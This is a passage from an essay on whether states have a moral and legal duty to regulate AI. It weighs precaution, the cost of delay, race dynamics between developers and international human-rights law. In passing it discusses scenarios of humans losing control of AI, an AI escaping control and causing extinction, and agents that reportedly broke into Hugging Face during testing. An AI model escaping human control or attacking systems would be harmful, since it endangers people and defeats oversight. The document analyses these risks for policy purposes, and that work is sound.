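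The threat also seems realistic in the sense Gardiner's argument requires. The philosopher David Resnik counts a threat as plausible if there are good scientific arguments for it, even if it is very unlikely. Well before 2026, researchers had such arguments that people could lose control of AI, and the Hugging Face breach has made them harder to dismiss. A critic can therefore think extinction very unlikely and still accept that the threat is realistic.

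Maximin supports caution only if extinction is unacceptable, which hardly anyone denies, and if caution would prevent it. If one country bans superintelligence but developers elsewhere carry on, the worst outcome is extinction with or without the ban, so maximin gives that country no reason to prefer the ban. Maximin would favor an agreement among all the countries that can train frontier models, but no government can bring that about alone. Maximin therefore supports a duty to seek international limits more strongly than a duty to regulate at home.

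The most disputed condition is that caution sacrifices little. Someone who expects AI to cure most major diseases cares a great deal about the gains that caution might delay. Whether the condition is met also depends on the rule, since making developers report accidents would sacrifice very little, while stopping all progress for a decade could lead to many deaths. The economist Jonathan Aldred reads the condition differently, because he thinks some outcomes are so bad that no gain could outweigh them. On that reading, the risk of extinction would nearly always justify caution, but it would also mean turning down a cure for every disease to avoid any realistic chance of extinction, however small, which many people would not accept.

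Steel objects in *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* that Gardiner's conditions describe only easy decisions. Practically every theory recommends a precaution that has almost no drawbacks and is sure to prevent a catastrophe, so the rule gives little help when the drawbacks are serious. Mariam Thalos doubts in *There is no core to precaution* (2009) that precaution has a central rule.

An article in Lawfare nevertheless calls AI "a prime example" of a technology that suits maximin, and argues that regulation is justified if it reduces a meaningful risk of catastrophe. But under a strict maximin rule, reducing the probability of the worst outcome makes no difference unless it falls to zero. Independent testing might lower the chance of extinction from 1% to 0.1%, but extinction would still be the worst possible outcome.

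In *Weighing the Risks of Climate Change*, the philosopher Buchak (2019) offers a way to be cautious that takes probabilities into account. In standard decision theory, you multiply the value of each outcome by its probability. Buchak thinks a reasonable person may give bad outcomes extra weight. For example, if the better of two outcomes has probability *p*, a cautious person might multiply its value by *p*² instead of *p*, and multiply the value of the worse outcome by 1 − *p*².

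Suppose that extinction has a value of 0 and a good future with fast AI development has a value of 100. Suppose also that fast development carries a 1% chance of extinction and careful development a 0.1% chance, but that careful development slightly lowers the value of the good future, to *V*.

| | Value of fast development | Value of careful development | Careful development is better if |
|---|---|---|---|
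| Standard weighting | 0.99 × 100 = 99 | 0.999 × *V* | *V* is above 99.1 |
| Cautious weighting | 0.99² × 100 = 98.01 | 0.999² × *V* | *V* is above 98.2 |

The cautious person would give up as much as 1.8 points for the safer path, twice the 0.9 points that the standard weighting allows. If the safer path meant giving up 5 points, the cautious person and someone using the standard weighting would both choose fast development. Unlike maximin, this kind of caution limits how much a person would give up for safety.

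Buchak also gives governments a reason to lean toward caution. She thinks that if you are choosing for someone and don't know how much risk they would accept, you should assume they are as cautious as a reasonable person could be. She has future generations and the climate in mind, but an AI policy also risks the lives of billions of people who have not been asked. In her later article, *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* (2023), she argues that this aversion to risk is a better basis for the precautionary principle than a dislike of unknown probabilities. Her method needs probabilities, however, so it can help a government that has rough estimates but not one that has none.

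### When precautions are dangerous too

Sunstein objects that the strong version "leads in no direction at all". Regulation also creates risks, so a government that had to stop everything that might cause harm could neither regulate nor leave things alone. Strict testing of new medicines protects patients from bad drugs but also delays good ones, and some patients die waiting. If a country bans nuclear power, it may burn more coal. In 2001 the head of the US Environmental Protection Agency warned that the cost of removing arsenic from drinking water had forced some water companies to close, leaving their customers to dig wells that contained even more arsenic.

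The same problem arises for AI. If developers had to prove their models safe before release, some patients might die waiting for a cure, and companies might have to defend their networks without the best tools for finding flaws. Sunstein thinks people overlook such harms because they consider only some of a rule's effects. They mind losses more than they value equal gains, and they worry most about dangers that come easily to mind. A rogue AI is easier to picture than a patient who dies because a drug arrived two years late.

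Even so, Sunstein supports precautions when the stakes are extreme. His book *Laws of Fear* calls maximin appealing for extremely bad outcomes whose probabilities are unknown, although he has since warned that it has serious problems. Druzin and colleagues point out that he favors "a large margin of safety" against such catastrophes, as long as regulators choose the cheapest measures that work. Opponents of AI rules who cite him therefore leave out part of his view.

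Steel thinks the strong version can survive Sunstein's objection, but he rejects one defense of it, which relies on Ross's view that harming people is usually worse than failing to help them. A government might use this view to argue that harm from AI matters more than missing out on cures. But passing a law is also an action. If the law leads to deaths, the government has arguably done harm, whereas protecting the public from developers is a way of helping, so the distinction could count against regulating.

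Steel relies instead on proportionality, which he divides into consistency and efficiency. A version of the principle specifies how serious the harm must be, how much evidence there must be, and what to do about it. Consistency requires that the version a government uses to justify a precaution not also recommend against that precaution. Efficiency requires choosing the less costly of the precautions that pass this test.

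Suppose a government restricts any activity if there is some scientific evidence that it could cause human extinction. This rule would support compulsory testing of frontier models. It would count against testing only if there were similar evidence that testing could cause extinction, which is hard to imagine. A rule against anything that might cause deaths would both support testing and oppose it, because testing might delay cures.

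This version is less likely to justify a ban in only one country. Opponents might produce evidence that the ban would give the lead to a more reckless rival, whose models could then cause extinction. If that evidence were as good as the evidence against the country's own developers, the government could not consistently use this version to justify the ban. And if testing protected people as well as a ban, testing would be more efficient because it costs less.

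A critic could object that this avoids the contradiction by setting a convenient threshold. A patient's death while waiting for a drug is then no reason against testing, simply because he is not the whole of humanity. Steel's partial answer is that the death still counts against a precaution when the government compares it with another, and that what the principle recommends is separate from whether a government should follow it in a given case. Precaution is then a reason to regulate that enough deaths from delay could outweigh.

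### From the right to life to a duty to regulate

The UN's principles on business and human rights leave unclear whether a state's duty to protect people covers an uncertain risk of catastrophe. Druzin and colleagues, three law professors in Hong Kong, argue that international law does cover such risks and already obliges states to regulate AI to make extinction less likely.

They begin with the right to life, which appears in the main UN treaty on civil and political rights and in regional treaties in Europe, the Americas and Africa. They also consider it part of customary law, which binds states whether or not they have signed a treaty. At its simplest, the right forbids states to kill people arbitrarily. That doesn't help much with AI, because private companies train most frontier models and human rights law places duties only on states.

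But states also have a positive duty to protect people's lives from other threats. The European Court of Human Rights applied this duty to a waste site in *Öneryıldız v. Turkey* (2004) and to a natural disaster in *Budayeva v. Russia* (2008). The duty requires a state to set up laws that effectively deter threats to life and, for dangerous activities, to regulate licensing, operation, security and supervision. Druzin and colleagues conclude that the duty would extend even to an AI system that had escaped human control, because the threat does not have to come from a person.

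They then argue that the duty includes precaution. In General Comment 36, the UN Human Rights Committee interprets the right to life as requiring states to respond to "reasonably foreseeable threats", and says they can violate the right even if nobody dies. It also endorses a precautionary approach to climate change and other environmental damage. The Inter-American Court of Human Rights took a similar position in a 2017 advisory opinion, OC-23/17. The European Court cited precaution in *Tătar v. Romania* (2009) when it found that Romania had not properly assessed the risks of an industrial site, although that case concerned the right to private and family life. The International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea advised in 2011 that states sponsoring seabed mining must act on "plausible indications of potential risks". In 2024 it advised that states do not need scientific certainty before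 they limit the damage greenhouse gases do to the oceans.

If the duty to protect life includes precaution, and AI is a grave but uncertain threat to life, then states must regulate AI. Druzin and colleagues do not say exactly how, but the European cases at least suggest that a state would need laws on licensing and supervision, and could not rely only on companies' promises.

Rulings from 2025 strengthen parts of this argument. The most important is the International Court of Justice's unanimous advisory opinion, *Obligations of States in respect of Climate Change* (2025). According to UNRIC's *Climate*, a summary from a UN information center, the court found that a lack of absolute certainty does not excuse inaction and that the duties bind every state under customary law. Gilbert + Tobin's *A landmark climate verdict* adds that states owe the duty to prevent significant cross-border harm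 to the international community as a whole. In 2006, a World Trade Organization panel had found no authoritative ruling that precaution was a general principle of international law. The European Court also went further in *Cannavacciuolo v. Italy* (2025), holding that Italy had violated the right to life by failing to deal with toxic waste near Naples, even though nobody could show exactly how the pollution had affected each resident's health.

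None of these rulings is about AI. Scientists broadly agree that greenhouse gases warm the planet and that toxic waste makes people ill, and the uncertainty is mostly about how much harm they do, when and to whom. With AI, experts still disagree about whether the threat of extinction exists. A court could accept everything in the climate opinion and still decide that precaution does not extend to a threat whose existence is disputed.

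### Where the legal argument is weakest

Courts have often required proof of a more definite danger than anyone can yet show for extinction from AI. In *Osman v. United Kingdom* (1998), the European Court of Human Rights held that the police must protect a threatened person if they knew, or should have known, of a "real and immediate risk" to that person's life. Druzin and colleagues think later decisions have relaxed this standard for grave threats to society as a whole. The decisions only partly support this view. In *Öneryıldız* and *Budayeva*, people had already died. In *Daniel Billy v. Australia* (2022), the UN Human Rights Committee considered a threat that rising seas would pose in 10 to 15 years. It did not find that Australia had violated the islanders' right to life, partly because there was still time to protect them, but it did find violations of other rights.

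Governments would struggle to claim that they did not know about the danger after the AI Security Institute's tests and the public warnings from senior researchers. A British court might well find a major AI cyberattack foreseeable. It would be harder to establish that extinction was foreseeable, so the case for a legal duty is stronger for a cyberattack.

Courts also disagree about whose lives a state must protect. The Inter-American Court holds a state responsible for serious damage abroad if the cause lies in its territory or under its control. On that view, the United States could violate a Brazilian's right to life by failing to regulate a developer in California. The European Court has been more restrictive, ruling in *Duarte Agostinho v. Portugal and 32 Others* (2024) that young people in Portugal could not bring a climate case against the other 32 countries because they were not within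 those countries' jurisdiction. If it treated AI the same way, Portugal might owe its residents protection from a dangerous model, but the court could not require the same of the country where a company trained the model.

Enforcement is harder still. Druzin and colleagues prefer human rights law partly because it already has courts and committees that can hear complaints. But the United States, home to several of the leading developers, is outside the European system, has never ratified the American Convention on Human Rights and has not agreed to let individuals complain to the UN committee. The International Court of Justice's climate opinion is not binding, and China Daily notes that a state claiming reparations must show that the wrongful act caused the injury. Because states owe the duty to the whole international community, a country could in principle object before it suffered any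 damage, but it would still need a court with jurisdiction over the state it accused. For now, the main penalty for a powerful state would probably be damage to its reputation.

Even a perfect legal argument would not by itself show that governments have a moral duty, since laws can require things that morality doesn't. *Justifying the Precautionary Principle as a political principle* (Bermejo-Luque and Rodríguez-Alcázar, 2023) defends precaution on political rather than moral grounds. The judges of the International Court of Justice also saw limits to what law can do, calling climate change "more than a legal problem" and writing that a lasting solution needs human will and wisdom (quoted in A&O Shearman's *The ICJ and the climate crisis*).

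Promises are one way to connect the two. A state that ratifies a human rights treaty has promised to protect life, and keeping promises is among the basic moral duties on Ross's list. This argument works only if the promise covers uncertain threats from new technology, which the lawyers dispute. A more direct argument is that people have a moral right to life regardless of any treaty, and that a government ought to reduce a grave threat to it when it can do so without unreasonable burden. People in other countries would have that right too, even if they were outside a court's jurisdiction. But anyone making this argument still has to show that the threat is realistic and the burden reasonable.

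## The moral cost of slowing AI down

A rule that saves lives by making AI safer could also delay AI, and if AI is going to cure diseases and end poverty, some people will die waiting for it. The American venture capitalist Andreessen (2023) made this argument bluntly in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*. He wrote that AI could prevent deaths from causes including car crashes, pandemics and friendly fire in war. He concluded that "any deceleration of AI will cost lives" and that letting people die by preventing AI from existing is "a form of murder". If he is right, the five-step argument could count against regulation, because the lives at stake would be those of the sick and the state would have a duty not to interfere.

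### Two claims about delay

Andreessen's conclusion depends on the claims that slowing AI down does harm and that it does more harm than it would prevent. Someone can accept that delay is harmful and still think it justified, like a surgeon who postpones an operation to run more tests.

A reply in Fortune (2023) questioned whether anyone seriously wants to slow AI down in science and medicine, and asked about the lives that AI could end. Hardly anyone wants to slow medical research, but because frontier models are general-purpose, a limit on training them would also hold back the medical research that relies on them. Miotti's ban would rule out the systems from which optimists expect the most cures. Some rules would therefore almost certainly have a moral cost.

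Whether the deaths caused by slowing AI down outweigh the danger of not slowing it depends on how large each is, and Andreessen estimates neither. Calling the deaths murder doesn't help answer the question. If failing to prevent a death is murder, then a developer that skips safety work is also a murderer when someone dies as a result, and so is anyone who could have saved a life by giving more to charity.

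### A break-even sum

Whether delaying AI saves lives overall depends on how many deaths AI would prevent and how much the delay lowers the chance of everyone dying. About 60 million of the world's 8 billion people die each year. Suppose, for illustration, that AI would prevent 10% of those deaths. A year's delay would then lead to 6 million deaths that AI would have prevented, or 0.075% of everyone alive. To save as many lives on average, the delay would have to lower the chance of everyone dying by 0.075 percentage points.

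| Share of deaths that AI would prevent | Lives lost to a year's delay | Cut in the risk of extinction that would make up for it |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 600,000 | 0.0075 percentage points |
| 10% | 6 million | 0.075 percentage points |
| 50% | 30 million | 0.375 percentage points |
| 100% | 60 million | 0.75 percentage points |

At a 10% share, if someone thinks the risk of extinction is 1%, a year's delay only has to lower it to 0.925% to be justified. A year of safety research might well achieve that. But someone who thinks the risk is 0.05% could not justify the delay even if it eliminated the risk, because it would save 4 million lives on average and lose 6 million. Much of the disagreement about delay therefore comes from disagreement about how likely a disaster is.

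This calculation counts every death equally, although most people who die in a given year are old and extinction would also kill children. If each person AI saved gained 10 years of life and each person killed in an extinction lost 40, the break-even point, measured in years of life, would fall to about 0.02 percentage points. If AI could make old people young again, the break-even point would rise back toward the original figure, because each person who died from delay would also lose many decades of life.

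The calculation also ignores poverty. If AI raised economic growth from 2% to 10% a year, starting a year late would leave incomes about 7% lower in every later year for as long as the fast growth lasted. That matters a great deal to someone who cannot afford enough food. However, while the 60 million deaths are a fact, the share that AI would prevent is a forecast, as is the risk of extinction. The calculation also assumes that a delay makes AI safer, which may be false if a less careful rival uses the time to catch up.

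### Growth against extinction

The Stanford economist Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, counts wealth as well as lives. He imagines an AI that raises growth to 10% a year but carries a fixed chance of killing everyone in each year of use. Society has to choose how long to run it. Another year is worth the risk as long as

growth rate ÷ yearly risk of extinction > value of a year of life

Economists value a year of life for the average American at around $250,000, which is about six times average annual consumption of about $40,000.

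If the yearly risk is 1%, the left side is 10, so society should start. As people get richer, though, they value staying alive more relative to further consumption, and society should stop once the right side also reaches 10. How soon that happens depends on how fast the value of extra consumption falls, which economists describe with a number called gamma. If gamma is 1, each doubling of consumption adds the same amount to a person's well-being. If it is 2, each doubling adds half as much as the one before, so well-being approaches an upper limit as consumption grows.

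In Jones's model, how long society should run the AI depends heavily on gamma, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses value as people get richer. With gamma at 1, society should run the AI for 40 years, becoming 55 times richer and accepting a one-in-three chance of extinction. With gamma at 2, it should stop after four and a half years, 57% richer, having accepted a 4% chance. If the yearly risk is 2% instead of 1%, society should not start at all. Jones describes these risk figures as "completely made up", and they mainly show how sensitive the answer is to the assumptions.

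In a second version of the model, society faces the whole risk at once, when it adopts the AI. Jones calculates the highest risk worth taking, both with and without AI also halving the death rate, which would double life expectancy from 100 to 200 years. He includes an extreme case in which AI makes everyone infinitely rich.

| Gamma | 10% growth | 10% growth and doubled lifespans | Infinite wealth | Infinite wealth and doubled lifespans |
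|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 26.9% |

With gamma at 2, infinite wealth would make life only about a sixth better than an average American's life is now, and ordinary growth would provide half of that improvement anyway. Infinite wealth therefore justifies an extinction risk of only 7%. Extra years of life do not lose their value in the same way, so doubling lifespans raises the acceptable risk much more than infinite wealth does. A 10% risk, roughly what Hubinger fears, would be too high if AI only made people richer but acceptable if it also doubled their lifespans. The moral case for speed is therefore much stronger when it rests on medicine than on wealth, at least for people who are already comfortable.

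These limits come from comparing AI with no AI, not with safer AI. Jones notes that it may be best to wait until the risk stops falling. Houlden (2024), in *'The AI Dilemma'*, added pauses to the model. After correcting an error in the code in 2025, Houlden found that some pause was the best choice in certain cases. Jones treats a 10% chance of extinction as no worse than the certain death of a tenth of the population, and many people would disagree.

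### When to launch superintelligence

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, better known for warning that AI could wipe out humanity, has recently made a careful argument for speed. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) compares building superintelligence to heart surgery, rather than to Russian roulette as critics often do. The operation might kill the patient, but the disease will if the patient keeps putting the operation off. About 170,000 people die every day, and Bostrom thinks superintelligence could cure their diseases and reverse aging.

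Suppose people have 40 years left on average, and superintelligence could raise that to 1,400 by keeping their death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old. If *x* is the chance that superintelligence kills everyone, launching it raises life expectancy as long as (1 − *x*) × 1,400 is more than 40, which is true for any risk below 97%. If superintelligence added only 20 years, the risk would have to be below 33%.

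Like Jones's limits, these figures compare launching now with never launching. Bostrom goes on to ask how long to wait if safety research lowers the risk each year. These are some of his results:

| Yearly reduction in risk | Best wait if the risk starts at 5% | If it starts at 20% | If it starts at 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | No wait | No wait | No wait |
| 10% | No wait | 8 months | 9.4 years |
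| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years |

Waiting is pointless if safety research achieves nothing, and it need not last long if the research is very fast. The longest waits are justified when the pace of research is between these extremes. So even Bostrom's argument supports a delay of several years if the danger is as great as some researchers believe and safety research is making steady progress.

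The table probably overstates the harm of short delays. Bostrom assumes everyone has a constant 2.5% chance of dying each year, a rate chosen to give people an average of 40 more years of life. The actual rate is under 0.8%, since much of the world's population is young. If safety research lowers the risk from AI by 10% a year, his formula favors waiting only when the risk starts above about 19%. With the actual death rate, that threshold falls to about 6%.

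Bostrom also thinks a pause would do the most good late in development, because researchers can learn far more about a system's safety once they have built it. He would build the system quickly, then pause for months or a few years before deploying it widely, an approach he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth". However, a system can be dangerous before anyone deploys it, as the Hugging Face breach showed.

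Bostrom does not think his analysis supports any particular policy, and he lists many ways a pause could backfire. If it came too early and seemed pointless, people might reject a later one that was needed. Work might move to military programs or less cooperative countries. Computing power might keep growing during the pause, making progress afterwards sudden and more dangerous.

### People who do not exist yet

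Bostrom's calculations cover only people alive now. In *Full speed ahead!*, the Swedish mathematician Haggstrom objects strongly to this, partly because Bostrom wrote some of the founding papers of longtermism, the view that improving the far future is a key moral priority.

In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom (2003) estimated how many people could live around the stars of our galactic neighborhood. Even on his most conservative estimate, each second of delay in settling them prevents more than 10 trillion possible lives. He nevertheless concluded that reducing the risk of extinction matters more than speed. Galaxies last for billions of years, so a delay of a few decades would waste only a tiny part of the opportunity that extinction would eliminate. Since one percent of a billion years is 10 million years, he reasoned that lowering the risk of extinction by one percentage point would be worth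 a delay of over 10 million years.

By this reckoning, which counts every possible future person, a year's delay is worthwhile if it lowers the risk by just one in a billion. When only people alive now count, the break-even point is 0.075 percentage points, or about one in 1,300, so counting all possible future people makes delay roughly 750,000 times easier to justify. If only the next 80 billion people count, along with the 8 billion alive now, the break-even point falls to about 0.007 percentage points.

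Many philosophers reject the idea that we owe anything to merely possible people. On what Bostrom calls a person-affecting view, extinction is bad because of what it does to people who exist at some time, and nobody suffers from never being born. Scanlon's contractualism supports a similar conclusion, since someone who never exists has no complaint. Bostrom noted in 2003 that someone who holds a person-affecting view should care more about speed, because living people need the new technology before they die of old age.

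It is hard to say what we owe future people, even if we assume there will be some. A major policy changes who has children with whom, and when, so different people are born. Hardly anyone in the distant future could complain that the policy had made her worse off, because without it she would not have existed. Yet most people think a government that buries leaking nuclear waste wrongs whoever lives there in 200 years. This suggests a duty to leave decent conditions for whoever comes later, which would give governments a reason to prevent people from living under AI systems they cannot control. It is less clear that this duty requires us to ensure there are future people at all, as an argument about extinction needs it to.

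Another objection is that the number of possible future people is so large that it outweighs everything else. A government that took such numbers literally could ask living people for almost any sacrifice in return for a tiny reduction in risk. Haggstrom cares about future generations but wrote in 2016 that he was "extremely uneasy" about politicians using one of Bostrom's calculations of this kind to guide policy. The argument also depends on the danger being real. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) points out that doubts about extinction from AI weaken the case for longtermism and may make work on poverty and global health more attractive.

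Giving the future more weight doesn't always favor caution either. When Jones did this in his model for the case of infinite wealth, with gamma at 2, the highest acceptable risk fell from 7.1% to 3.1% if lifespans stayed the same, but rose from 30% to 91% if they doubled. In his model, people have children at the same rate however long they live, so longer lives make the population grow faster forever.

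A government can give future generations some weight without settling whether they count morally in their own right, because living people care about them. Many people want their grandchildren to have grandchildren. Haggstrom complains that Bostrom's calculations leave out such wishes, which are a reason for caution even on a view that counts only the living.

### Which rules cause delay

In the calculations so far, a government chooses the length of a delay directly, but many rules would cause very little delay. A developer can publish its safety plans and report accidents without interrupting its training runs. Independent testing might hold up a release. If it took a month, and AI would prevent 10% of deaths, 500,000 more people would die, and a cut of about 1 in 16,000 in the risk of extinction would make up for it. This probably overstates the deaths, because delaying a release by a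 month would not necessarily delay cures by a month. Bostrom notes that many new treatments have to go through long clinical trials, which a government worried about deaths from delay could also speed up.

Slowing development itself does more harm. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, the economist Gan (2026) models a developer that divides its computing power among serving customers, improving its models and safety research. At full speed, its AI takes 18 months to go from automating all software engineering to beating top experts at almost everything, with a 75% chance that humans permanently lose control. Under one alternative, the developer first puts all its computing power into safety research, then follows the original schedule up to a year late. Because its computing power has grown in the meantime, it can keep to that schedule with a smaller share of that power and use the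 rest for safety.

This plan reduces the risk to 8% even if safety research is considerably less productive than Gan's main scenario assumes. Customers lose 13% of the value of AI services over five years, including all of the value from the first two. If safety research is as productive as the main scenario assumes, the plan of this kind with the smallest loss delays development by seven and a half months, and customers lose 4.1%. Gan takes key figures from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that is unusually worried about AI, so the 75% is a judgment rather than a measurement. He also does not convert lost services into lost lives. But his model includes a rule that moves computing power from customers to safety research without taking any from the work of improving models, so it does not delay new capabilities.

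A government does not have to decide in advance how long to slow AI down. *Technology Speed Limits* (2026) studies a regulator that is unsure how dangerous a technology is. Waiting gives the regulator time to learn but postpones the benefits. The regulator can also learn by letting the technology expand, but expansion is irreversible. Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that a speed limit that changes with the evidence gives the public the best guaranteed result, even if the company developing the technology knows more than the regulator and cares too little about harm to others. If the evidence is reassuring, the limit rises and the delay shrinks. The proof assumes that the regulator can enforce the limit and sets it for the public's benefit, which many critics of regulation would doubt.

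Tests can shorten a delay for the same reason. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* includes eight scenarios in which developers test a system repeatedly and launch it when the results are good enough. Testing cut the average wait from 6.3 years to 4.2 in one scenario and lengthened it from 1.5 years to 3 in another. People were better off on average in all eight. So Andreessen's argument is much stronger against a long, fixed pause than against compulsory testing, and it hardly applies to disclosure.

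### Who gains and who bears the risk

The total number of lives at stake doesn't show whose lives they are. Bostrom thinks people who are old, sick or poor should generally want superintelligence sooner than people who are young, healthy and comfortable should. Jones likewise expects poor people to accept more risk for growth, because extra consumption is worth more to them. Anyone who gives priority to the worst off therefore has a reason to favor speed.

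The argument that AI should be developed quickly to help the world's poorest people depends on the benefits reaching them. Andreessen cites an estimate by the economist William Nordhaus that the creators of a technology keep only about 2% of its value and the rest goes to society, but the estimate does not show who receives that share. Many people in poor countries die of diseases that existing drugs can treat, so a new cure would not save them unless somebody paid to deliver it. A government that used their poverty as an argument for speed would owe them some assurance that they would receive any new treatments.

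Self-interest is also a reason not to let the people building AI decide how much risk is worth taking. In *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, Binder (2021) was surprised by how easily a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity as a whole, but found that selfish people who value their own survival should be willing to take even more risk.

Haggstrom points out that Bostrom's comparison with surgery leaves out consent. A dying patient may reasonably choose a dangerous operation, but that choice does not entitle the surgeon to operate on anyone else. Haggstrom would require the consent of a solid majority of the world's population, though not of everyone, before anyone builds superintelligence. No institution can hold such a vote, so for now the choice would fall to national governments.

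## Why voluntary restraint may not be enough

A government that has decided how much risk is acceptable could trust developers to stay within that limit without a law. Developers sometimes hold back on their own. In September, OpenAI halted the rollout of a new model over safety concerns, according to *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026). Anthropic recently delayed training its next model by six weeks, according to *AI leaders beg* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026).

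People who think voluntary restraint is not enough usually start from the premise that developers have a duty to take care. They add that competition penalizes developers that are more careful than their rivals, so some developers will probably fall short of this duty even if all of them mean well. A government can change the incentives of every developer in its territory at once, which no single developer can do. They also argue that the rules must be binding, because advice and public promises leave incentives mostly unchanged.

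### Why careful companies might race

Suppose two companies must each choose whether to develop AI carefully or fast. The numbers measure how good each result is for the companies, counting both profit and danger.

| | B is careful | B goes fast |
|---|---|---|
| **A is careful** | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 0, B gets 4 |
| **A goes fast** | A gets 4, B gets 0 | A gets 1, B gets 1 |

If company B is careful, company A gets 4 by going fast and only 3 by being careful. If B goes fast, A gets 1 by going fast and nothing by being careful. A therefore does better by going fast whatever B does, and the same is true for B. So both go fast and get 1 each, when they would have got 3 each if both had been careful. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. It can happen even if the companies aren't greedy, because A's managers may believe that the world will be safer if A wins.

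A promise from B does not help, because A gains from going fast even if it believes B. A legal fine for going fast can remove that gain. With a fine of 2 points, going fast is worth 2 against a careful rival and −1 against a fast one, while being careful is still worth 3 and 0. Any fine above 1 is enough, because without it going fast gains a company exactly 1 in either case. Both companies are then careful, so neither pays the fine and each gets 3 instead of 1. A company could therefore sensibly ask for a law that restricts it. But the fine must be larger if offenders often escape, for example above 4 if regulators catch one in four.

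In *AI exemplifies the 'free rider' problem*, the philosopher Juvshik compares careful AI research to a city's subway. Everyone benefits from having one, but each passenger would rather others paid for it. Similarly, if one company paused its research, its competitors could get ahead and still benefit from safer development. He concludes that rules must be enforceable, because without the threat of punishment companies might not follow them, just as many passengers might not buy a ticket.

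Real companies make this choice repeatedly, which gives voluntary restraint a better chance. Each could agree to be careful until the other goes fast, and then to go fast forever. A company that broke the agreement would gain 1 point once and lose 2 points in every later round. If *d* is the chance of another round, the expected loss is 2*d* ÷ (1 − *d*), which exceeds the 1-point gain when *d* is above one third. So restraint can last without a law if the companies can see what their rivals are doing and expect the competition to continue. But a developer that thinks the next model might settle the race permanently has much less reason to hold back.

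### When checking is enough

A company that goes fast against a careful rival might get 2 instead of 4, perhaps because it worries more about an accident that would ruin it too. Being careful is then the better choice if the rival is careful (3 against 2), but going fast is still better if the rival goes fast (1 against 0). Each company wants to be careful, but only if the other is too. Game theorists call this an assurance game.

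Each company's choice now depends on how far it trusts its rival. If A thinks B will be careful with probability *q*, being careful is worth 3*q* to A on average, and going fast is worth 2*q* + (1 − *q*), or 1 + *q*. Being careful is better when *q* is more than one half. If inspectors can convince each company that the other is probably being careful, both will be careful without any fines.

Voluntary restraint gets harder as the number of companies grows. Suppose there are six, and each benefits from being careful only if all the others are careful too. To choose caution, a company must think it more likely than not that all five rivals will be careful. If it trusts them equally and judges each one separately, it has to be about 87% sure of each, since 0.87 to the fifth power is about one half. A single company that refused inspection could set off a race among the rest. There may therefore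 be a case for a law that makes inspection compulsory, even when fines for going fast are unnecessary.

It is hard to tell which of the two games AI developers are playing. Some executives have offered to slow down if everyone else does, but that doesn't settle the question, because companies in both games would rather all be careful than all race. The games differ in whether a company would stay careful once it was sure that its rivals were. Anthropic's delay suggests that it will give up some time without that assurance, but six weeks is a fairly small sacrifice.

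### More rivals and more information

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a more detailed model, in which several teams race to create the first transformative AI. Each team has a capability between 0 and a maximum, *μ*, with every value equally likely. It then chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. The team with the highest score, calculated as capability minus safety level, wins. The winner's safety level is the chance that its AI works as intended, so a winner with a safety level of 0.7 has a 30% chance of causing a disaster.

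A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. If *e* is 0, the team doesn't mind who wins, and if *e* is 1, it thinks a rival's success would be as bad as a disaster.

Armstrong and his colleagues look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices that no team can improve on by changing only its own. Suppose first that there are *n* teams and none of them knows how capable anyone is, including itself. A team that cuts its safety by a tiny amount, *ε*, raises its chance of winning by *ε* ÷ *μ*. If *s* is everyone's level of safety, winning is worth *s* × *e* more to the team than losing. On the other hand, the team had a 1-in-*n* chance of winning anyway, and in that case the cut only makes a disaster more likely, at a cost of *ε* ÷ *n*. The gain and the cost are equal when

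*s* = *μ* ÷ (*e* × *n*)

unless this comes to more than 1, in which case every team chooses complete safety. Below that limit, doubling the number of teams halves the level of safety. A team with many rivals will probably lose, so it seldom suffers for its own carelessness, but it gains as much as before from cutting corners.

The danger also depends on what the teams know. If *μ* is 2 and enmity is at its maximum of 1, Armstrong and colleagues' formulas give these chances of disaster:

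| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

A team that learns it is weak has a reason to gamble. If everyone's capability is public, the leader also has to worry about the team just behind it. When *e* is 1, the leader chooses a safety level equal to its lead, up to a maximum of 1, because with any more caution the second team could benefit from cutting corners to overtake it. A leader that is 0.2 ahead therefore chooses a safety level of 0.2 and has an 80% chance of causing a disaster, while a leader that is at least 1 ahead can be completely safe.

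More rivals do not always raise the risk of disaster. If each team knows only its own capability and *μ* is 10, so that capability counts for much more than cutting corners, the chance of disaster falls from 1.3% with two teams to 0.5% with five. Only weak teams cut corners in this case, and a weak team is less likely to come first out of five. When enmity is low and capability matters little, it can also be safer for every team's capability to be public than for each team to know only its own.

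These results complicate the case for inspection. In an assurance game, evidence that rivals are being careful encourages restraint, but evidence that they are catching up could discourage it, and a safety test often reveals both. An inspector could see everything and publish only what is relevant to safety. That may be easier for a public agency with a duty of confidentiality than for companies that share results directly.

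The percentages are not forecasts, because the model assumes a single finish line and that only the winner can cause a disaster, whereas the agents that broke into Hugging Face in July were still in testing. Armstrong and colleagues suggest building trust, sharing technology, merging projects and agreeing to take fewer risks. When five teams don't know their own or each other's capabilities, halving the enmity between them cuts the chance of disaster in the model from 60% to 20%. Armstrong and colleagues do not conclude that governments must pass laws. Their model supports coordination, but showing that the state should provide it takes a further argument.

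### Why the state should set the rules

Ferretti makes such an argument in *An institutionalist approach to AI ethics*, drawing on John Rawls and Samuel Scheffler, who favor a division of moral labor between public institutions and everyone else. In their view, governments are responsible for making society just, while people and businesses mainly support fair institutions and obey their rules. People can then live their own lives without constantly working out what justice requires. In his summary for Justice Everywhere, Ferretti gives three reasons why governments are better placed than companies to make society just.

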